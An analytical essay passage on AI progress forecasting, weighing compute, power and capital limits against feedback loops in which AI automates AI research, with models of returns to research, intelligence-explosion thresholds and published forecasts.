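Power is another limit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If total power demand grew at that pace, it would pass 600 gigawatts within five years, more than the United States now uses on average for all purposes. More efficient chips could deliver more compute from the same power,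 but efficiency would have to improve very quickly to make up for a halt in new power supply.

Capital runs out on a similar schedule. Anthropic's third-quarter spending amounts to almost $40 billion a year. Four more years of fourfold annual growth would bring that one company's spending to $10 trillion, about a third of the present US economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as running out of GDP. This limit would rise if AI made the economy grow, but there is little sign of that so far. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

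A single company can grow much faster than the economy for a while by taking a larger share of it. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which helps them buy more chips, and better models bring in more revenue. But outside investors still pay for most of these companies' spending, so growth in that spending depends heavily on what investors expect. If investors lost confidence, the growth of compute could slow long before limits on power or GDP slowed it.

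Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so user demand doesn't appear to be the constraint. The shortage gives companies a reason to build more data centres. Until those are built, it also makes reserving chips for research more expensive for a laboratory that could use them to sell access to its models.

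Local opposition to data centres led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled projects worth 85 billion dollars over three years. This is modest beside the industry's spending, since Anthropic alone now spends that much in a little over two years. Opposition has probably delayed growth more than reduced it, though new laws could have a larger effect than individual cancellations.

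### Forecasts for a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in compute would do to the time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective training compute, and that algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones equation with experimental compute as the only research input. On the balanced path, efficiency then grows in proportion to the growth rate of experimental compute. If experiments and training keep constant shares of a company's research compute, the result is

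$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \eta\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by one percent and the algorithms stay the same. The estimate is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The 1 in the brackets represents the direct effect of bigger training runs, and $\gamma/\beta$ represents the effect of the better algorithms that more experiments produce. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon also halves.

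The formula requires $\eta$ to stay constant. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms but used different amounts of compute. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope on logarithmic scales explained 91 percent of the remaining variation across all 30 data points. Correcting for models that had used their compute inefficiently raised this to 95 percent. The largest models still fell slightly below the line, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

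The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then reach a 50 percent time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, they would reach the one-month horizon seven years later than on the old trend.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after growth slows. If a horizon doubles every seven months for the first 14 months and every 14 months after that, four doublings take 42 months instead of the 28 they would take without the slowdown. Eight doublings take 98 months instead of 56, so the delay grows from 14 months to three and a half years. The delays get much longer if $\eta$ also falls as compute grows, as results from the largest models hint.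 Whitfill and colleagues find that a one-week horizon would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

Historical data offer only limited support for the causal claim. At OpenAI, research compute and the time horizon both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate. But much else in the industry also grew exponentially, and any two exponential trends fit each other well. The data can't establish what would have happened if compute growth had slowed while everything else kept growing.

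The more important weakness is that the model leaves out labour. Making compute the only research input rules out in advance the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and add labour in an appendix, where halving the growth rate of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because they assume that labour grows only 1.6-fold a year, like OpenAI's staff.

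AI labour could grow much faster than that. If compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year and its growth rate halved, the appendix's coefficients imply that research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to compensate. That is not outlandish, given how quickly laboratories are expanding their use of coding agents. But the calculation assumes that extra labour remains useful even when experiments are scarce, and whether AI labour can replace compute in this way is disputed.

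One recent result suggests that growth in computing capacity doesn't explain all AI progress. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this score as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The world's computing capacity had not started growing faster beforehand. But a single model is weak evidence, and Anthropic's own compute may have grown faster than the world total.

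### Erdil and Kokotajlo on the next few years

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who previously helped run Epoch AI, is among the best-known sceptics of a sudden acceleration. In November 2026, he discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the chance of a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the stock of chips stays fixed, and the supply of data not generated by AI stays roughly fixed. Better AI systems use these resources efficiently enough to produce still better systems, and the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fades. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20 percent chance of such a singularity within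 three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent.

Kokotajlo expects full automation of AI research soon, with slightly better than even odds for 2027, and thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Today's models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but Kokotajlo expects such limitations to disappear quickly once progress speeds up. This prediction answers Erdil's doubts only if AI can do excellent research before those limitations disappear. If excellent research requires learning from little data, the acceleration may not start when Kokotajlo expects.

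Patel, who hosted the discussion, had recently moved towards Kokotajlo's view. Two weeks earlier, Patel had predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that automated research would then compress a great deal of progress into one year.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is late only compared with other forecasts. Even without acceleration, algorithmic efficiency would rise more than a millionfold by then if it kept tripling every year. Erdil's forecast has moved a long way. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades.

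Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Still, they agreed that their probabilities are not so far apart in practice, because even a 20 percent chance of such rapid change would call for a serious plan.

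## The case for speeding up: AI that does AI research

Growing research effort may be what keeps AI progress steady. Until recently, companies increased that effort by hiring researchers and buying chips. People who expect acceleration think AI models will do more and more of the research themselves, so that the pace no longer depends on how fast companies can hire and build.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

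In 1965, I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. This only gives a reason to think the process could continue. Each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer to find.

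Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that the gains from each round of AI self-improvement should get bigger. He compared this to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, which makes the yearly interest grow, whereas spending it leaves the yearly interest the same. Technology has grown roughly exponentially even though the human brains improving it have stayed roughly the same. Yudkowsky argued that it would be very odd to see the same curve once the research also improves the researcher.

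Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to "flatline or FOOM", where "FOOM" means a sudden, enormous rise in ability. A flatline is easy to produce with a compiler, a program that translates code and makes it run faster. A compiler that processes its own code becomes faster once, and a second pass finds almost nothing more to improve. Self-improvement would continue at a familiar pace only if diminishing returns cancelled the feedback almost exactly, which he thought unlikely.

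One reader objected that the equation for reinvested interest, $dy/dt = my$, works for any value of $m$, so it contains no sharp line between slow and fast. That is true, but only because the equation assumes exponential growth. The important question is whether the speed of improvement rises more than proportionally with what has already been achieved, or less.

### Three kinds of growth

Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the sum of elasticities on which self-sustaining acceleration depends. If it and all outside inputs stay constant, algorithmic efficiency follows

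$$\dot{A} = g_0 A^{\mathcal{E}},$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate at the start, when $A = 1$. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three regimes: growth fizzles out if $\mathcal{E}$ is below one, stays exponential if it is exactly one, and keeps accelerating if it is above one. In the last case, the equation reaches infinity after $1/((\mathcal{E}-1)g_0)$ years.

The table starts each regime at the same pace, with efficiency tripling every year.

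| Years | Efficiency, $\mathcal{E} = 0.8$ | Efficiency, $\mathcal{E} = 1$ | Efficiency, $\mathcal{E} = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |

With a sum of 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after about four and a half years. Real progress would fall behind the equation well before then. After one year, the three columns are still close together, and published estimates of the annual gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold for pretraining small models to tenfold for the whole training process, so one year of data would not be enough to tell the regimes apart.

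The range of outcomes between flatline and FOOM is also wider than Yudkowsky suggested. The growth rate changes in proportion to $A^{\mathcal{E}-1}$, so if efficiency $A$ improves a thousandfold, a sum $\mathcal{E}$ of 0.9 halves the growth rate and a sum of 1.1 doubles it. If efficiency triples every year, a thousandfold improvement takes more than six years. Progress could therefore look steady for years even if the sum is only close to 1, especially while companies keep adding chips and staff.

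### Once around the loop

To estimate the strength of the feedback, Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links. Efficiency raises capability, capability raises research effort, and research effort raises efficiency. With $R$ for research effort, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

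Subtracting the first term from both sides and dividing by $1 - \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1 - \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The division is valid as long as past discoveries don't make growth accelerate on their own. The fraction is the return to research, $\gamma/\beta$ in the Jones equation.

The product is the further percentage improvement that follows from a one percent improvement. Suppose researchers make an algorithm one percent more efficient. The resulting models are slightly more capable, which raises research effort. If the extra effort lasts, it eventually raises efficiency further, by the return to research times the percentage increase in effort. When the product is above one, this further gain exceeds the original one percent, and the gains grow each time around the loop.

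A weaker loop can still matter a lot. If the product is 0.5, a one percent improvement leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of two percent, so the feedback doubles the effect of the researchers' work. But growth slows again if outside inputs stop growing.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated this condition in September 2026, measuring capability with the ECI. They set the return to research at one, which was their rough estimate. To link efficiency to capability, they used the relationship between models' ECI scores and their training compute, assuming that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute. The score rises by 6.5 points when compute grows 2.7-fold, or by about 15 points when it grows tenfold.

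The remaining link, from capability to research effort, has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start of this period and a fourfold uplift at the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is $\ln 4/16 = 0.087$, or about 9 percent per point, so the product is $1 \times 0.087 \times 6.5 = 0.56$. The uplift would have had to be almost twelvefold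 over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

All the inputs are uncertain. The next table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the calculation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Staff supply only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Better algorithms raise ECI half as much as equivalent compute | 0.28 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year instead of threefold | 0.38 |
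| AI made engineers a fifth less productive at the start | 0.65 |
| All the uplift came from the last eight ECI points | 1.13 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |

The fourfold uplift is probably the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only engineers' work, which is one part of research effort. If staff supply a third of that effort and computing power the rest, quadrupling the staff's output raises the total only 1.6-fold. The calculation also combines the uplift from Claude Mythos Preview's system card with the ECI score of a different model, Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scored higher, the same uplift should be spread over more points, which lowers the result.

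The figure of 6.5 may also be too high. Methods that mainly help large training runs would achieve less if compute stopped growing. Newer models also tend to use more compute and better algorithms, so simply comparing models can lead researchers to credit compute with gains that came from the algorithms.

The estimate of algorithmic progress could instead be too low, because it covers only pretraining. If efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1. The threshold then drops to about 7 percent per ECI point, and Anthropic's 9 percent would exceed it. But AI labour has probably made research effort more than triple each year, which lowers the return. The evidence is therefore compatible with a loop anywhere from well below the threshold to slightly above it.

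### Why the loop is getting stronger

The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest ECI points may have added much more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the entire fourfold uplift came from the last eight points, each of those points added 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

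Their model also contains a reason for this rise. Better AI raises research effort more when AI does a larger share of the research. Suppose that one ECI point is worth as much as a fraction $\theta$ more AI labour of the old quality. If AI labour makes up a share $S_K$ of research spending, then

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \theta S_K.$$

Older data suggest that $\theta$ is between 0.15 and 0.3. An extra ECI point then raises research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent if AI labour makes up a tenth of research spending, and by 7.5 to 15 percent if it makes up half. So the loop can get stronger as laboratories give AI more of the work, even if each new model is no bigger an advance than the last.

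With a return to research of one, this version of the model requires AI labour to make up slightly more than half of research spending, even at the higher value of $\theta$. That can't happen if experiments continue to take most of the budget, however much of the human work AI takes over. At the lower value, even having AI labour make up all the spending would not quite be enough for the loop. A return of two would halve these requirements.

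### Full automation on a fixed stock of chips

The strongest case for acceleration is about what happens once AI can do all the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model, in which better algorithms let companies run more AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort then rises at least in proportion to efficiency, so progress accelerates if the return to research is above one.

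Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the return probably exceeds one. They compared progress in AI software with growth in the number of researchers and found that the software had probably improved faster. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a leading system at a given level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. But this comparison leaves out growth in the computing power used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues included both researchers and computing power and got a return of one, right at the threshold.

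Eth and Davidson expect two effects. First, the pace of progress jumps because companies can soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Without the second effect, this jump would fade. Second, if the return exceeds one, progress keeps accelerating from that higher pace. The first systems able to automate AI development could then produce dramatically better ones within months.

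The two main obstacles are that a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments and that training a new generation of models can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need, so both could speed up along with the research. This reply is most convincing for experiments on small models. It is weaker if researchers can only judge a new method by trying it at the largest scale, because they may use the compute they save to train even larger models.

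Epoch AI thinks limits on parallel work could also cause delays, because some ideas depend on earlier results. Making AIs think faster or improving their judgement would reduce these delays more than just running more of them.

### Acceleration before anyone can see it

Burtsev calls the ratio of feedback to growing difficulty a reproduction number, the term that epidemiologists use for the average number of people whom each infected person infects. In symbols, it is

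$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the feedback, $\chi$ is the share of it that remains after testing, training and deployment, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which research gets harder.

Now suppose that a lucky discovery gives a laboratory a small lead, $\xi$, over its expected path. The lead changes over time according to

$$\dot{\xi}(t) = -v\sigma\,\xi(t) + v\chi a\,\xi(t - \tau),$$

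where $v$ is the speed of progress and $\tau$ is the time it takes for an improvement to come back as better research. The first term shrinks the lead because the laboratory now faces harder problems. The second increases it because better AI helps with the research. If $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is above one, the second effect wins and the lead grows.

Both terms contain $v$. If a company doubles its speed by spending more, it doubles both effects and leaves the balance between them unchanged. A laboratory can therefore make very fast progress without any self-amplification. The reverse is also possible, because a loop that has only just crossed the threshold amplifies very slowly. Near the threshold, the lead grows at a rate of about

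$$\frac{v\sigma(\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} - 1)}{1 + v\sigma\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}\tau}.$$

Suppose efficiency triples every year, the difficulty exponent is one, and improvements take half a year to feed back into research. With a reproduction number of 1.1, the lead takes ten years to double. The pace of progress grows at about the same rate, so after a year the annual gain in efficiency has increased from threefold to roughly 3.2-fold. No existing estimate is precise enough to detect that change. With a reproduction number of 2, the lead doubles in about 15 months.

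The delay also limits how explosive the loop can become. However fast the research goes, a lead grows at most $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$-fold in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the lead can at most double every six months. Toby Ord similarly shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot become infinite unless the time each loop takes quickly approaches zero.

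Burtsev also simulated several strengths of feedback. In these simulations, artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies halfway to the ceiling of current methods, superintelligence lies four-fifths of the way there, and research gets harder as AI approaches the ceiling. The resulting dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose a starting pace loosely based on expert surveys and invented most of the other values.

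| Feedback | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Always below the threshold | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Briefly slightly above it | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Moderately strong | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Even the feedback that never crosses the threshold brings superintelligence forward by 22 years, but AGI by less than three. The gains accumulate over time, so the later milestone moves much more. Two forecasters could therefore nearly agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree by decades on when superintelligence will follow.

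Measuring one laboratory may also miss part of the loop, because laboratories learn from each other. Suppose that each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.8 from its own work and gains another 0.3 from the other's discoveries. Their combined reproduction number is then 1.1, which is enough to sustain acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Greater secrecy would weaken this effect.

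### Loops through revenue and chips

All of this holds the number of chips constant, but better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add such economic loops to the condition. Let $y$ be the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by one percent. If we leave out the effect of extra data, acceleration requires

$$L + y\,\varepsilon_{C,T} + y\,r\,s\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1,$$

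where $L$ is the strength of the loop through research alone, $\varepsilon_{C,T}$ is the response of capability to training compute, $r$ is the return to research and $s$ is the share of computing power in research effort. The second term represents larger training runs. The third represents the additional research that more chips allow.

With the values used above and two-thirds of research spending going to compute, the sum is $0.56 + 10.8y$. It exceeds one if each ECI point raises output by a little over 4 percent. AI has gained many ECI points in the past few years, but its effect on the output of the whole economy has been far below 4 percent per point.

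For a single company, output can be measured as revenue, which makes the requirement look much less extreme. If a company's revenue triples while its models improve by 15 points, revenue grows about 7 percent per point. However, some of this growth comes from customers who are only now adopting AI and would have bought the older models too. The calculation also assumes that extra money always buys chips at the same price. One company can get more chips by outbidding others, but the whole industry can't.

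*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these loops together with loops between different fields of research. Better software helps engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips help researchers improve software. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

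Five percent is a modest amount of automation, but full automation of software research is a very large assumption. The simulation is best read as evidence that other loops could make up for weak returns in software.

In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research institute Forethought puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent. It gives about 65 percent for the loop in which AI improves chip technology and about 80 percent for the loop in which AI helps produce more chips. The likelier loops are also slower, because new chip designs take years to reach production and new factories take years to build. Acceleration is therefore more likely over a decade than over the first year after automation.

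### Narrow and broad acceleration

Algorithmic efficiency could improve faster without a similar change in the rest of the economy, because AI needs only narrow capabilities to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these from the broad capabilities that make AI useful elsewhere.

The growth rate of broad capability is the growth rate of efficiency multiplied by how strongly broad capability responds to efficiency. Suppose the growth rate of efficiency rises 20 percent each year, but the response weakens by 30 percent each year because AI lacks data on messier work. The growth rate of broad capability then falls 16 percent each year, even though the research loop keeps accelerating.

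Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Computers can quickly check results in software optimisation and much of mathematics, so AI can improve in these areas by trial and error. Progress there could be very fast while AI improves only slowly at tasks that depend on judgement or on knowledge of a particular workplace.

The narrow loop may still improve broader capabilities. An AI that only optimises algorithms might discover how models could learn from far less data, or keep learning after release. This would remove one of the main reasons broad capabilities lag behind.

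### Who expects acceleration

The available forecasts concern different events. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. If effective compute were growing twelvefold a year, tripling that rate would mean growing about 1,700-fold a year. The panel made its forecasts before much of the recent progress in coding agents.

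In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This estimate is higher, but it is for a different event. Such a system could automate AI research, but progress would not necessarily accelerate afterwards.

Forethought's 50 percent estimate, by contrast, applies only if automation has already happened. Multiplying it by Clark's 60 percent gives a 30 percent chance that AI can automate its own research by the end of 2028 and that the software loop then sustains acceleration. The result is rough because the two estimates come from different people and use different definitions of automation. It falls between Ege Erdil's 10 to 20 percent for a software-only singularity within three years and Daniel Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50 percent.

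Dwarkesh Patel moved towards Kokotajlo's view in large part because AI has advanced rapidly in mathematics. That advance is weaker evidence about AI research, where results are harder to check.

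## How quickly improvements to AI become harder to find

People who agree on how much AI helps researchers can still disagree about whether progress will speed up, because they expect good ideas to run out at different rates. The return to research expresses this rate as a single number. The longest records for estimating it come from software that people improved without AI.

### The record in software

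*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates the return for five kinds of software and for the US economy. It fits the Jones equation with random noise added, because real progress is uneven. Its best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. The paper converts each version's gain in playing strength into the computing time it would save, and measures research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day.

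For each of the other four kinds of software, they had only one figure for progress, the average pace over a period of four to 21 years. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. The last column of the table gives a simpler estimate, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If the model is right, each range has a 90 percent probability of containing the true value.

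| Field | Period | Return to research | Uncertainty | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
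| US economy | 1948–2014 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 0.27 |

Four of the five software estimates are above one, but only the range for logic solvers, which check whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, is entirely above one. That estimate has a weak basis because Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the usual two-year doubling for chips with a remark in another paper's abstract that better programs had helped at least as much as better chips.

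Chess has the best data, and its return is probably below one, though the difference from one isn't statistically significant. The chess data also show that the simple ratio can be badly wrong. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year while the number of tests grew 23 percent, which gives a ratio of 2.4. But with the fitted exponents, that growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Efficiency grew much faster partly because it jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network. Using the simple ratio means treating this temporary pace as permanent, which makes the estimate three times too high.

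Estimates for a young field like AI could be misleading in the same way. The close match between the two estimates for computer vision provides little reassurance, because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions under which effort and efficiency typically grow exponentially together, which is when the simple ratio is correct.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate for AI

Eth and Davidson define the return, $r$, as the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient also does research twice as fast. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

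$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}.$$

This is the earlier ratio $d/k$, where $d$ measures how much rarer improvements become and $k$ measures how much faster the search for them gets. The ratio equals one when $r = 1$, so under full automation $r = 1$ is the dividing line between progress speeding up and slowing down.

Suppose the first doubling after automation takes 30 days. With a return of 0.7, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises roughly 30-fold in just under a year and much more slowly afterwards. With a return of three, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Taken literally, the equation then implies infinitely many doublings within 81 days. Efficiency rises quickly in the first year even with a return of 0.7, because Eth and Davidson assume that automation gives research a large initial boost.

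Their estimate of $r$ starts from the figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They also consider algorithms in general, where the median improvement on large problems was 28 percent a year, while programming employment and the number of computer science degrees grew about 7 percent a year. That gives a return of four, although most programmers don't research algorithms. They then adjust for gains that training efficiency doesn't measure, such as better prompting and entirely new abilities. Two such adjustments could each double the return. Their best guess is that $r$ is between one and four.

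All of these figures come from periods when computers were also getting faster. To account for a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson reduce their range to between 0.5 and 2, based on judgement rather than measurement. Their original range was entirely above the threshold for acceleration, but the reduced range extends below it. They also expect the return to fall eventually, reaching zero when software is as good as the hardware allows, so acceleration is more likely if automation comes early, while many improvements remain.

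### Why rising trends reveal so little

More years of the same smooth growth would not settle the matter. If effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, each is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and many pairs of exponents in the Jones equation fit equally well. Erdil and colleagues give a rule for how much information is lost. If the logarithms of effort and efficiency have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ observations are worth only about

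$$n_{\text{effective}} = n(1 - \rho^2)$$

for estimating the exponents separately. The US series has 67 annual figures and a correlation of 0.974, so it is worth about three observations.

Researchers can still estimate the ratio of the exponents, which is the return, if they assume that research effort causes progress. But the US data barely support that assumption. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six fits implied that more research slows progress. The Stockfish estimate is firmer because testing and efficiency did not rise in step.

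Estimates for AI have the same problem and rely on a much shorter record. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If only research staff matter, and their number grows 2.5-fold a year, the return is $\ln 3 / \ln 2.5 = 1.2$. If only chips matter, and their capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the return is 0.92. A return above 1 implies that progress will accelerate and a return below 1 that it will slow, so the forecast depends on which input researchers count. They would learn more from a laboratory that suddenly changed its research effort and kept everything else the same.

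### Threefold or tenfold a year

The growth of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain as well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training text, and let better methods stretch both over time. In simplified form, it is

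$$\text{loss} = \frac{a}{(N e^{\mu t})^{x}} + \frac{b}{(D e^{\nu t})^{y}},$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, $D$ is the amount of text and $t$ is the year. The other letters are constants that the data determine. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so better methods multiply effective compute by $e^{\mu + \nu}$ each year.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose 2.8-fold a year. The 95 percent range is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this estimate with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and a study of falling prices found about threefold.

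Anson Ho has since argued for a much higher figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guesses that efficiency across all of training grows about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This estimate includes training after pretraining, for which companies publish very little data. It also includes better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for most of the gain.

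If training became ten times more efficient each year, it would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. The two models' designs don't differ enough to explain a gain that large. Better data could explain more of it. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and needed only 3 percent of the compute. Some of the measured gain may also come from methods that help more in larger training runs.

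Other ways of measuring progress give results that are even further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds growth of about 1.6-fold a year from a public training contest that holds the data and model size fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead tracks the least compute any model has needed to match an existing level of capability. The last column of the table shows the return each figure would imply if research effort tripled every year.

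| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Implied return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training a small model, fixed data and size | 1.6-fold | 0.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 0.9 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including better data | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 60-fold | 3.7 |

The two highest returns are probably too high for predicting self-improvement. A company that is catching up can copy the leaders' methods or train on their models' answers, which the leaders cannot do. The tenfold figure includes the benefits of better data, but the threefold growth in effort includes only staff and computing power. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data, and if that spending has grown faster than staff and computing power, the true return is lower than 2.1.

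Gains also arrive unevenly, which yearly averages don't show. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. When useful ideas are rare, a few of them can produce most of the progress. A decade of data then contains only a couple of these finds, so a smooth growth rate is little help in predicting when the next one will come.

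### Who found the gains in the NanoGPT contest

The 1.6-fold figure comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a GPT-2-level model quickly. All contestants use eight H100 chips and aim for the same loss. The contest's records also show individual improvements in more detail, and *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) sorts the first 77 by where each idea came from.

Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas that contestants adapted from elsewhere made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented themselves another 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total 31-fold speed-up. Most of the borrowing came early. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, the training method Muon, compared with a third of the later records.

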